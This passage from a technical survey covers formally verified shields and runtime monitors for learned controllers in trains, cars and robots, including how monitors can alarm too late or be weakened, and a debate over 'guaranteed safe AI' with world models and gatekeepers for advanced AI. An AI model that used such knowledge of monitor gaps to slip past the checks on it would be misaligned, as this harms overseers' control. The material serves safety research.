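With B = 5 and the bounds θ₁ = 0.7 and φ₂ = 0.5, a train at 20 metres per second needs 66.7 metres to stop. Once measurements improve the bounds to θ₁ = 0.86 and φ₂ = 0.2, it needs 48.8 metres, and the same proof applies.

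Besides the usual conditions on a loop invariant, the user must prove that at least one command is always permitted and that tighter bounds never make the invariant harder to satisfy. The second condition ensures that learning something new cannot turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

**Estimating the unknowns.** For the track with unknown slope, the train measures ωᵢ = f(xᵢ) − ηᵢ at position xᵢ, where ηᵢ is noise with standard deviation σ. Since f changes by at most k per metre, f(x) is at most ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ| + ηᵢ. This is an ordinary inequality that the user can prove without probability theory. The noise is unknown, so the shield takes a weighted average of several such inequalities and adds a margin:

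```
f(x)  ≤  Σ λᵢ(ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|)  +  z·σ·√(Σ λᵢ²)
```

The weights λᵢ add up to 1, and z depends on the failure probability allowed for this estimate. For 10⁻⁸, z is about 5.6.

Averaging more measurements reduces the noise but includes readings from farther away. If σ is 0.2, k is 0.01, and the measurements are 2 metres apart behind the train, the bound exceeds the average reading by 1.12 with one measurement, by 0.46 with 25, and by 1.10 with 100. The best number of measurements depends on the track and the sensor, so the shield can leave the choice to a learned policy.

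This policy must choose the weights, and how much of the allowed failure probability to use, without relying on the measured values. If it could take 1,000 measurements of the same quantity and keep only the most favourable, a margin that fails once in a thousand times would fail about 63 percent of the time. A measurement used in one control cycle also cannot be reused in later ones, because it may have influenced where the train went next. The train can still carry an earlier bound forward along the track without using any more of the allowed failure probability.

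In every cycle, a shield program extracted from the verified controller checks the learned agent's proposed command against the current bounds. If the command fails this check, the shield replaces it with a safe one, such as full braking.

The system starts with a safety budget, typically a small number such as 10⁻⁶, and each noisy estimate uses up part of it. If too little remains, the shield skips the update and keeps the bounds it has. Feng and colleagues prove that the entire run is safe with probability at least 1 minus the budget, however long the run lasts. Once the budget is exhausted, the shield still protects the train but stops learning, so on a new stretch of track the train may have to use its global limit for the slope.

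The shield was tested in simulation with agents trained by reinforcement learning. In one test, a train carries goods up and down the same hill, and in another it has to adapt to different tracks. A robot with a lamp searches for a bridge at night, and an aircraft tries to work out whether an intruder is following the collision-avoidance rules. The table shows average scores (higher is better) and how many times agents without a shield crashed during training.

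| Task | No shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield | Training crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 |
| Train, irregular tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 |
| Train, regular tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 |
| Robot and bridge | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 |

No shielded agent crashed during training or testing. The robot learned to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. With a fixed shield it never learned to cross, because the shield could not use what the lamp revealed. On the hill, Hoeffding's inequality worked better than Chebyshev's, as expected from the earlier numbers. The shield added less than 15 percent to the training time. Of the 32 proof obligations, 27 needed at most a trivial hint from a human.

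The scores are good evidence that learning reduces the performance lost to caution. The absence of crashes is only weak evidence for the probability guarantee. Each setting used three random seeds, and most had a failure-probability budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode, so failures would not show up in a few thousand episodes. The budgets also add up during training, to 0.0004 over 4,000 full-length episodes of the train.

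The theorem assumes that the measurement noise is independent and has a known distribution. A sensor that always reads 0.3 too low violates this assumption, and averaging its readings does not remove the error. In the example with 25 measurements, the margin for noise is 0.22, which is smaller than that error.

### Verifying a car that steers by camera

A camera's image depends on the light and the weather as well as on the car's position. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a world model, a neural network g(s, z), to generate the image a camera would record in state s under conditions z. Each component of z is a physical quantity, such as the brightness of the scene, that can take any value in a stated range. Despite the word "stochastic" in the title, the paper assigns no probabilities to these values,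 and its guarantee covers the worst case over all of them.

Earlier researchers used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which generate images from a state and a vector of random numbers. Those numbers have no direct physical meaning, so an engineer cannot tell whether a proof for all values between −1 and 1 covers dusk lighting.

The world model is easier to analyse. The state determines the geometry of the image, and the conditions then rescale and shift its features:

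```
new feature  =  (1 + γ(z)) · old feature  +  β(z)
```

Here γ and β are linear functions plus a constant. The only unusual operation for a verifier is the product of two uncertain quantities, which a standard method bounds above and below with planes. Akinwande and colleagues train the network on simulated camera images in less than a minute on one H100 GPU. The network reproduced unseen images more faithfully than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters.

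The procedure for verifying the car divides the starting states into cells. It samples random starts and conditions in each cell to look for a failure. If it finds none, it computes enclosures of the states the car can reach, splits cells where the enclosures are too large, and follows several steps together to preserve the links between them. It also works backwards from the obstacle for cells that are still undecided.

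On an emergency-braking problem with grey images and an existing GAN, the procedure resolved every cell, either proving it safe or showing that it contained a failure. The best earlier verifier had left 38 percent of the state space undecided. With colour images and the new world model, the procedure resolved over 80 percent. Nobody had previously reported verification results for that version.

In training, the conditions stay fixed during a drive, but the verifier lets them change independently at every step, so dusk could turn to noon between two decisions. This makes the proof harder but covers any change within the stated ranges. The proof still covers only a fixed number of steps and only images that the network can generate. It does not bound the difference between those images and real camera images.

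A proof without probabilities can still support a probabilistic guarantee. If a car is proved safe for all conditions within the ranges, and records show that conditions stay within them for the whole drive on 99.9 percent of drives, then the car avoids a collision in the modelled system with probability at least 99.9 percent. This bound doesn't require knowing how likely each condition within the ranges is.

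### The worst case of a probability

A single step can involve both chance and free choice. For example, a gust may follow a known distribution while the model's error is known only up to a bound. We can then ask for the highest probability of a collision under any permitted choice of error.

An interval Markov decision process is a finite model for this kind of question. In each state, the controller chooses an action. Each possible next state has an interval of probabilities, and the environment chooses any values within the intervals that add up to 1. Suppose full braking leads to one of three outcomes:

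| Next state | Probability | Chance of a collision from there |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped safely | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0 |
| Still close to the obstacle | 0.005 to 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Collision | 0.0001 to 0.002 | 1 |

In the worst case, the collision has its maximum probability of 0.002, the state close to the obstacle has its maximum of 0.08, and a safe stop has the remaining 0.918. The chance of a collision is then 0.002 + 0.08 · 0.01 = 0.0028. For a longer drive, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards, choosing the best action and the worst probabilities at each step.

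A physical system has infinitely many states, so *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2025) divides the state space into cells. It gives the probability of moving from one cell to another as an interval, from the lowest to the highest value among all starting points in the first cell.

For example, suppose a car's speed is between 10.0 and 10.2, and it brakes at 5 for 0.1 seconds while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects its new speed. Without noise, its final speed would be between 9.5 and 9.7. The probability that its final speed is between 9.4 and 9.6 is therefore at least 0.157 and at most 0.683. If the model's acceleration can also be wrong by up to 1, the final speed without noise is between 9.4 and 9.8, so the lower limit on the probability drops to 0.023 while the upper limit stays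 the same.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each of six variables into 20 parts gives 64 million cells, and the ordinary method stores an interval for every pair of cells and every action. When the noise in each variable is independent, one can instead store an interval for each part of each variable, which reduces the number of intervals per starting cell and action from 64 million to 120. On systems with six and seven variables, where existing methods gave trivial results, Mathiesen and colleagues found controllers that reach a goal and avoid unsafe states with a guaranteed probability above 0.95. Their benchmarks also include learned models, both neural networks and Gaussian processes.

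A guarantee that holds with probability 0.95 over a fixed number of steps is far weaker than a dL theorem, but it applies to systems with noise that no bounded disturbance can cover. If the intervals come from data, the guarantee also needs a confidence level for their correctness. For instance, an engineer may have 99.9 percent confidence that all the intervals are correct, and the intervals may imply a collision probability of at most 0.0028. Adding the 0.001 risk that some interval is wrong gives a total of at most 0.0038. Reporting the two risks separately is more informative, because more test data can reduce only the risk of a wrong interval.

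### Logics for programs with random steps

Platzer's stochastic dL, published in 2011, keeps dL's repetition α* but replaces its nondeterministic choices with random ones. A program runs α or β with stated probabilities, and `x := *` assigns x a random number between 0 and 1. The logic therefore cannot model a driver whose behaviour has no known distribution. Its differential equations can include continuous random noise, written dW.

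For example, suppose a car follows a faster one, and the gap y between them changes according to

```
dy  =  0.5·dt + dW
```

The gap grows by 0.5 metres per second on average, with random fluctuations. A certificate bounds the probability of a collision. It is a nonnegative function that does not grow on average and is at least 1 wherever the cars touch. If y is the gap in metres, e^(−y) is a certificate, because the drift decreases it at a rate of 0.5·e^(−y) and the noise increases it on average at the same rate. By the argument about the gambler, the probability that the gap ever reaches zero is at most the initial value of e^(−y). For an initial gap of 10 metres, that is about 0.000045. The total risk stays this small over unlimited time because the risk at each moment falls as the cars move apart.

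Certificates of this kind bound probabilities but do not give averages such as the variance of a position. *A Hoare Logic for Continuous-Time Stochastic Processes* (Imada and Hsu, 2026) presents a logic that can prove both probability bounds and averages. Its programs use steps of length dt instead of differential equations. In each step, a variable can change by a multiple of dt and can also move up or down, with equal probability, by a multiple of √dt. The meaning of a program is the set of all limits as dt approaches zero.

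To see why the random step is √dt, take a particle that starts at x = 0 and only moves randomly. The average of x² after one more step is

```
½(x + √dt)² + ½(x − √dt)²   =   x² + dt
```

so the average of x² always equals the elapsed time, however small the steps are. One proves this as an ordinary loop invariant, and a further rule transfers it to the limit. The rule applies only to statements that survive the limit. For example, dt > 0 is true of every step length but false at zero, while dt ≥ 0 remains true.

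Imada and Hsu proved 21 properties of ten programs. One program checks a device every 5 seconds, and each check has a 1 percent chance of putting the system into an error state for good. If n is the number of checks made and t the elapsed time, the invariant includes

```
P(error) = 0.01·E[n]      and      5·E[n] ≤ E[t]
```

where E stands for the average. After T seconds, the error probability is therefore at most 0.01·T/5 = 0.002T. After 100 seconds the bound is 0.2, close to the true value of about 0.18. After 500 seconds it reaches 1 and is empty, for the same reason as when failed estimates add up.

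The language has `if`, coin flips and `while`, but no free choice, arbitrary assignment or α*. A loop must end within a finite time as dt shrinks, so a theorem covers any stated duration T but not a program that runs forever. If the device could wait for any time longer than 5 seconds between checks, 0.002T would still be a valid bound, because fewer checks mean fewer errors. But the program could not express this variable wait without assigning probabilities to the waiting times.

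## Checking the model against the world, before and during operation

All the guarantees so far, probabilistic or not, are about a model. Engineers can compare the model with a simulator or recorded drives before anyone relies on the proof, and while the car drives, software can check whether the latest measurements fit the model.

### From a proved program to a check on measurements

ModelPlex, which supplies VerSAILLE's formula, can derive such a check from a verified hybrid program. Mitsch and Platzer developed it for use during operation, when software evaluates the formula for one pair of measurements at a time.

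Suppose the car's last measurements were x and v, and the new ones are x⁺ and v⁺. The proof covers the step between them if one pass α through the program's loop can lead from the old values to the new ones. In dL, this is the diamond formula

```
⟨α⟩ ( x = x⁺  ∧  v = v⁺ )
```

The axioms remove the program from this formula piece by piece, as in a safety proof, and quantifier elimination removes phrases such as "for some duration". Only arithmetic and comparisons remain, so a small processor can evaluate the result in every control cycle. For the car's controller, this gives

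```
x⁺ = x  ∧  v⁺ = v  ∧  t⁺ = 0  ∧  ( a⁺ = −b  ∨  (S ∧ a⁺ = A) )
```

The software must leave position and speed alone, reset the clock, and either brake or pass the test S before it accelerates. For the motion that follows, which starts at t = 0, the formula is

```
0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T  ∧  v ≥ 0  ∧  v⁺ ≥ 0
∧  v⁺ = v + a·t⁺  ∧  x⁺ = x + v·t⁺ + a·(t⁺)²/2
```

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) use "controller monitor" for a check on the commands and "model monitor" for a check that also covers the motion.

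ModelPlex also proves that whenever the formula is true of two consecutive states, the program has a run from the first to the second. If the car starts in a state that the safety theorem allows and passes the model monitor in every cycle, its measured states form a run of the verified program. The theorem then applies to all of them, even if the commands come from a neural network that nobody has analysed. The converse may fail because ModelPlex sometimes derives a formula that is stricter than the program, so the monitor can raise an alarm at a harmless step.

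With real sensors, a monitor that checked the exact equations above would raise an alarm almost every time, so a usable monitor needs a model with bounded error. With ε = 1, a car that brakes fully from 20 metres per second should be travelling at between 19.4 and 19.6 metres per second a tenth of a second later, and its position must also be within the range the model allows. Sensor errors widen these ranges.

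### Why an alarm about the physics can come too late

Like the adaptive shield, a controller monitor catches an unsafe command before the engine or brakes carry it out, and the proof guarantees that a safe substitute exists. A model monitor can only check motion that has already happened. When it raises an alarm, the car no longer behaves like the model, so the proof no longer guarantees that the substitute command is safe.

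In the earlier example, the car with worn brakes starts full braking at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from the obstacle, and slows down at 4 metres per second squared instead of the 5 assumed in the model. After a tenth of a second, the monitor measures a speed of 19.6 metres per second instead of the predicted 19.5 and raises an alarm. The car is now 38 metres from the obstacle and needs 48 metres to stop. The alarm can't prevent the collision because the fallback is full braking, which the car is already doing.

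Engineers can get an earlier warning by setting the alarm threshold below the error the proof allows. If the proof allows an error of 1 and the alarm goes off at 0.5, the alarm detects gradual wear during ordinary stops, while the theorem still holds. It gives no early warning of a patch of ice, because the available braking can fall from 5 to 2 between two measurements.

Sensor noise makes early detection harder. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.05 metres per second, an acceleration calculated from two readings a tenth of a second apart can be wrong by 1 metre per second squared. Comparing readings a full second apart reduces this error to 0.1, but the car travels about 18 metres during that second.

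### A highway controller, its specification and its simulator

The organisers of the ABZ 2025 conference on formal methods set a case study about an autonomous car on a highway. They supplied a written specification, the highway-env driving simulator and neural controllers trained in it. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* combines a dL proof, runtime monitoring and neural network verification for driving in a single lane.

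In the model, the other car may choose any acceleration within its physical limits at any time. The controlled car decides at least every T seconds, and its full braking may vary between a weakest rate b₁ and a strongest rate b₂. When it follows the other car, its invariant requires

```
x + v²/(2b₁) + L  <  x₀ + v₀²/(2b₂)
```

where x₀ and v₀ belong to the car in front and L is the length of a car. Even if the car in front brakes as hard as possible and the follower as weakly as possible, they stop without touching. At 20 metres per second, with b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 5, the follower needs 50 metres and the car in front 40, so the gap between them has to exceed 10 metres. When the controlled car is ahead, the proof uses the same idea in a frame of reference that moves at the speed limit. "Stopping" then means reaching that limit before the car behind catches up.

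KeYmaera X checked each of the two safety theorems, which cover trips of any length, in under 20 seconds. To connect the theorems with a network, the researchers added the network's three outputs to the program, one each for braking, keeping speed and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the largest output. The researchers also proved that the simpler formula they gave to the network verifier is equivalent to the original condition, which includes clocks and accelerations that are not inputs to the network.

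The first mismatch appeared before any verification. In the specification, the "brake" action always slows a moving car. In the supplied controllers, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller then adjusts the car's speed to match the target. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore speeds up to 15 m/s when the network "brakes". The proof did not apply to these controllers, so the researchers trained a new network that commands accelerations directly.

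The new network drove well in the simulator's ordinary traffic, but the verifier N³V found nearly 15,000 regions of unsafe decisions. When the car in front made an emergency stop and the controlled car's brakes were at their weakest, the controlled car crashed in 996 of 1,000 test drives. During training, the cars in front had rarely braked hard, and the controlled car had always had full braking power, although the specification allows for less.

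The researchers then used the ModelPlex formula during operation, both as a monitor that replaces an unsafe command with a fallback and as a shield that picks the safe action the network ranks highest. Each prevented every crash in the braking test and raised the average score from 5.4 to 16.5.

The researchers made training harder for a second network. In each control round, a surrounding car had a 15 percent chance of beginning an emergency stop, and most drives started in states from which a safe outcome was possible. They also assumed that full braking always delivers 5.

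| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 drives behind a braking car | 996 | 0 |
| Time for verification | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions of unsafe decisions | nearly 15,000 | 11,059 |
| Crashes reproduced in ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes reproduced behind a braking car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The second network's verification covered up to five cars instead of two, and its tests assumed stronger brakes, so the last two rows do not show that it was worse. But a network that did not crash in 1,000 random drives still had thousands of possible crashes from starting states that the drives had missed.

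Some of these crashes exposed an error in the simulator. In 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 behind a braking car, the controlled car crashed even when it braked fully from the start, although the theorem rules this out. The simulator advances the cars in time steps, and these crashes disappeared when the steps were shorter. For example, if a simulator uses 0.1-second steps and moves a car through each step at the speed it had at the start, a stop from 20 metres per second at a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared takes 41 metres instead of 40.

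The shield was meant to check commands only while the traffic behaved as in the dL model. The simulator deviated from the model so often that this rule would have switched the shield off in most states. The researchers therefore reduced the check to whether the current state satisfied the invariant. This kept the shield active but removed the evidence that the next step would follow the equations used in the proof.

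The researchers trusted their model over the simulator when the two disagreed because the written specification supported the model, and they concede that such a specification may not exist elsewhere. Without one, a disagreement shows only that at least one of the two is wrong.

### Monitoring a full driving system

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* applies a similar method to software used on real vehicles, although all its experiments ran in simulators. The controller follows a planned path by steering towards one waypoint after another. The proof covers accuracy but not collisions. It shows that the vehicle stays within a band around an arc to the waypoint, with the band's width set by ε, and that if the vehicle comes within ε of the waypoint, its speed is in the target range.

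Autoware computes its steering with trigonometric functions and its acceleration with filtered feedback, both too complicated for a direct proof. The verified model replaces them with arbitrary values for curvature and acceleration, which must then pass tests. It also describes the waypoint's position as seen from the vehicle, which removes the trigonometric functions from the equations of motion. Whether Autoware's actual commands pass the tests must still be checked.

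To answer it, a modified version of Autoware recorded its waypoints, states and commands on 163 routes through a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. A script written by hand, not generated by ModelPlex, then checked about 2,000 to 2,800 stretches of driving per simulator. With a position tolerance of 0.2 metres and a speed tolerance of 0.8 metres per second, the results were:

| Outcome | Simple simulator | AWSIM, with a physics engine |
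|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions of the theorem not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All tests passed, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All tests passed, waypoint missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Some test failed, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Some test failed, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

No stretch that passed all the tests missed its waypoint at any tolerance tried. The study treats this as confirmation that the monitoring is sound. However, the liveness theorem is a diamond formula, which guarantees only that some choice of commands leads to the waypoint. The theorem does not imply that the commands Autoware chose would do so, although they did on these drives.

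The share of successful stretches depended heavily on the tolerances. With a position tolerance of 0.05 metres, it fell to 63.9 percent in the simple simulator and 43.7 percent in AWSIM. The most realistic tolerances were 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 metres per second, so the experiment measured how accurate a model can be while Autoware still satisfies it.

The script checks Autoware's commands and the vehicle's positions but does not directly test whether the vehicle moved as the equations predict. This matters more in AWSIM, whose physics engine need not follow the idealised steering geometry used in the proof. Another weakness is that the statistics exclude 7 routes in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no logs because planning or control failed. All checks took place after the drives, and using them to intervene during a drive remains future work.

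### Changing the model without starting the proof again

When monitoring shows that a model is wrong, someone has to replace it and prove the new one safe. Fulton and Platzer proposed **verification-preserving model updates** in 2019 for this purpose. An update takes a dL formula and its proof script, and returns a changed formula with a proof script of its own.

A simple update replaces a symbol such as b with a measured value in both the model and the proof. A more ambitious one adds a disturbance to the equations, tightens the controller's tests to match and repairs the proof. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle, and requires the controller to keep away from the whole circle. A further update starts without a model and computes linear differential equations, a controller, starting conditions and a proof script from recorded runs and a safety condition.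 This brings learned dynamics directly into a dL proof, but only for a class of linear equations whose solutions reduce the proof to decidable arithmetic.

Engineers can apply several updates in advance and let the machine find out which of the resulting models is right. Suppose a car's brakes might deliver 3, 4 or 5 metres per second squared. Fulton and Platzer's algorithm works as follows:

1. Permit only commands that are safe according to every remaining model.
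2. Carry out one of them and measure the result.
3. Remove every model whose monitor rejects the measurement.

At 20 metres per second, the car initially has to allow 66.7 metres for stopping, which assumes a braking deceleration of 3 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second of full braking should then reduce its speed by 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres per second, depending on which model is correct. If the speed falls by 0.4, only the model with a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared remains, and 50 metres are enough from then on.

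The algorithm is safe if one of the starting models is accurate. Measurements never contradict that model, so it stays in the set, and every command has to satisfy that model's controller monitor. The learner can also choose commands to expose wrong models. If, for each wrong model, every state has a safe command that would expose it, the learner eventually eliminates all the wrong models with probability 1.

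In a simulated cruise control with an unknown factor in its acceleration, the algorithm had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, 204 fewer than an earlier shield built on a single model. It also earned a higher total reward. In another test, a car crossed an intersection with another car and then had to avoid a pedestrian. The algorithm restored the full set of models whenever it moved on to the next task. Both simulations were small, and the researchers translated the monitors into Python by hand.

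The assumption that one of the three models is accurate is strong. If the car's brakes delivered 4.2, precise measurements would eliminate all three. The published algorithm permits a command if every remaining model permits it, so with no models left, it would permit every command. An implementation should brake in that case. Adaptive shielding reduces the problem by using intervals for the unknown values instead of a short list.

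**Proved refactoring** is a more systematic way to reuse proofs, though for a narrower kind of change. In 2026, Prebet and Platzer expressed changes to a hybrid program as refinement formulas that KeYmaera X can prove. Some changes are always allowed, such as deleting one branch of a nondeterministic choice in a safety proof. Others are allowed only if a particular fact holds at that point in the program, such as a constant being positive. A change can also add a variable, but this is easy to get wrong. If `?y = 0; y := 1` is added inside a loop, the test fails on the second pass, so the proof no longer covers runs with more than one pass, even if nothing else uses y.

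With these rules, Prebet and Platzer turned an event-triggered model of a braking car into one with a clock in four steps. They deleted the motion beyond the braking point, added the clock, strengthened the test for accelerating, and replaced the rule "stop the motion at the braking point" with "stop it after at most T seconds". The last step requires proving that the car cannot pass the braking point within T seconds, which is the familiar calculation for the accelerating car. The tool extends this local result to the whole loop.

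They also returned to the ACAS X proof for aircraft. It uses two descriptions of the region in which an advisory is safe, one convenient for the proof and one that an aircraft's computer can evaluate quickly. The two agree only under certain starting conditions. Transferring the theorem from one to the other had taken over 200 proof commands, but took 16 with the new rules.

Refinement cannot directly justify a change that adds behaviour to a model, such as weaker brakes, stronger gusts or newly discovered obstacles. Refactoring therefore suits a controller that is becoming more specific, but if the model turns out to be too optimistic, the update has to repair the safety argument itself.

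### A mode that no sample contains

The updates and monitors above rely on what a person anticipated or a sensor recorded. A learned model can lack an entire mode of behaviour that never occurred in its data. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies this failure in world models that a language model writes as programs and a planner uses to predict the results of its actions. The usual acceptance test compares the program's predictions with sampled transitions of the real system.

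If a random run meets the missing mode with probability r, then N independent runs all miss it with probability

```
(1 − r)ᴺ
```

In one of the experiments, a cart moves along a line with a wall. The probability r that a random run hits the wall falls from 0.317 for the closest wall to 0.0024 for the most distant. At the most distant position, there is a 91 percent chance that none of 40 runs hits the wall. Testing the program on another 40 independent runs lowers this only to about 83 percent, and getting it below 1 percent takes more than 1,900 runs.

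A stricter tolerance in the acceptance test does not help, because a program that omits the wall is exactly right everywhere else. No score computed from the sampled transitions can distinguish it from the correct program, so detecting the omission requires the specification or prior knowledge.

A model is easier to test when there is a limit on how sharply its outputs can change. Suppose the learned model and the real system both have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and they differ by η at some point. They must differ by more than ε everywhere in the allowed region within a distance of (η − ε)/(2L) of that point. With L = 3, η = 1 and ε = 0.1, this distance is 0.15, so a sufficiently dense sample finds the error. The argument does not apply at a wall that stops the cart at once, or at the edge of the ice patch described earlier, because the dynamics there have no Lipschitz constant.

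In the cart experiment, a small reward lies to the left and a large one to the right, behind the wall. A planner with the correct model goes left, but one whose model lacks the wall drives right and stays pinned against it in every episode, losing nearly all the attainable reward. The same happened with a pendulum that has a mechanical stop, and with a vehicle in a plane with two patches that freeze its motion. In the vehicle experiment, random actions scored better than the planner in all 100 comparisons.

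Random driving rarely reaches the wall, but the planner heads straight for it because the model predicts a reward there. For the cart, Aguilar Martín also calculated the region where the acceptance test provably gives information about the model, and only about 2 percent of the planner's queries fell there.

The experiments with language models distinguished failures caused by missing evidence from failures to use the evidence well. Whenever the sample for the cart or the pendulum lacked the mode, the resulting program passed the test and misled the planner. When the sample contained the mode, models from the GPT-5 family wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. For patches in the plane, none of the 156 attempts, which included tests with a second model family, produced the exact rule. The models most often used a straight threshold instead of a region.

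Limits in the data only partly explain the failure in the plane. In one control experiment, the language model was given the region's shape, a circle, but not its location. It never found the right circle in 20 attempts, although a simple least-squares fit found it for 12 of the same samples. When the location was also given, the model inferred the remaining constant every time. A stronger language model may well do better, but the formula with r and N will still hold because no model can recover information that the sample does not contain.

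A dL proof about the program that omits the wall would not help either, because it would cover every run of that program but not the real cart's collision with the wall. A runtime monitor would detect the impact one step too late to prevent it.

### The dispute over world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of guarantee to advanced AI systems in general. The design has a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

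The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme with related aims, Safeguarded AI. In early 2024, ARIA planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for changing direction. AI progressed faster than expected, so the programme cancelled its machine-learning part and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann expects AI agents to write large numbers of proofs while people concentrate on the specifications and assumptions.

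Critics see the world model as the weak point of any such guarantee. In the highway study, the world consisted of two cars in one lane, and the specification, the simulator and the supplied controllers still defined braking differently. An AI system that gives medical advice or runs a company affects people, markets and other software, and nobody has equations of comparable quality for these. If the world model omits a way of causing harm, the proof does not cover it. A capable planner may even tend toward the omission, as the cart did toward its wall, without any intention to deceive.

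A first reply is that a world model can be inexact as long as the behaviours it allows include the true one, as the car model with ε = 1 includes both good and worn brakes. Ammann's plan accordingly calls for models that can express uncertainty without assigning probabilities to it. But allowing more behaviours makes safety harder to prove, as the braking car's growing stopping distances showed. A model of society loose enough to be true might permit so many outcomes that no useful action is provably safe.

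Supporters can also point out that every safety argument relies on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets people examine them. This is a good argument for stating assumptions. The highway researchers found the false "brake" action because the specification had defined the term. The argument is weaker for omissions, since a reviewer who does not know about the wall will not notice that it is missing from the code.

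Ammann's plan includes runtime monitoring as an additional layer of defence, and describes systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller under one certificate. How much monitoring helps depends on how quickly harm develops. If a monitor detects that the model of a slowly warming tank is wrong, there may still be an hour to shut the tank down, whereas the braking car had no time left.

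The strongest reply is to limit the task, for example by testing the brakes of one type of train, setting a bound with a margin, and keeping the train within the tested speeds. The evidence in this section supports guarantees of that kind, but it gives little support to a guarantee for an AI system that may act anywhere, because nobody has yet shown how to establish that a world model of that scope leaves out nothing important.

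ARIA's new starting point avoids much of this difficulty because a program's behaviour follows largely from the definition of its language and the design of the processor. A model of software can therefore be much more complete than a model of traffic. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by security testers, even on a manned helicopter. Neither of her reasons for the change concerns the difficulty of modelling the world, so the change is not a concession to the critics. ARIA still intends to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, where models will again have to describe physical processes and people.
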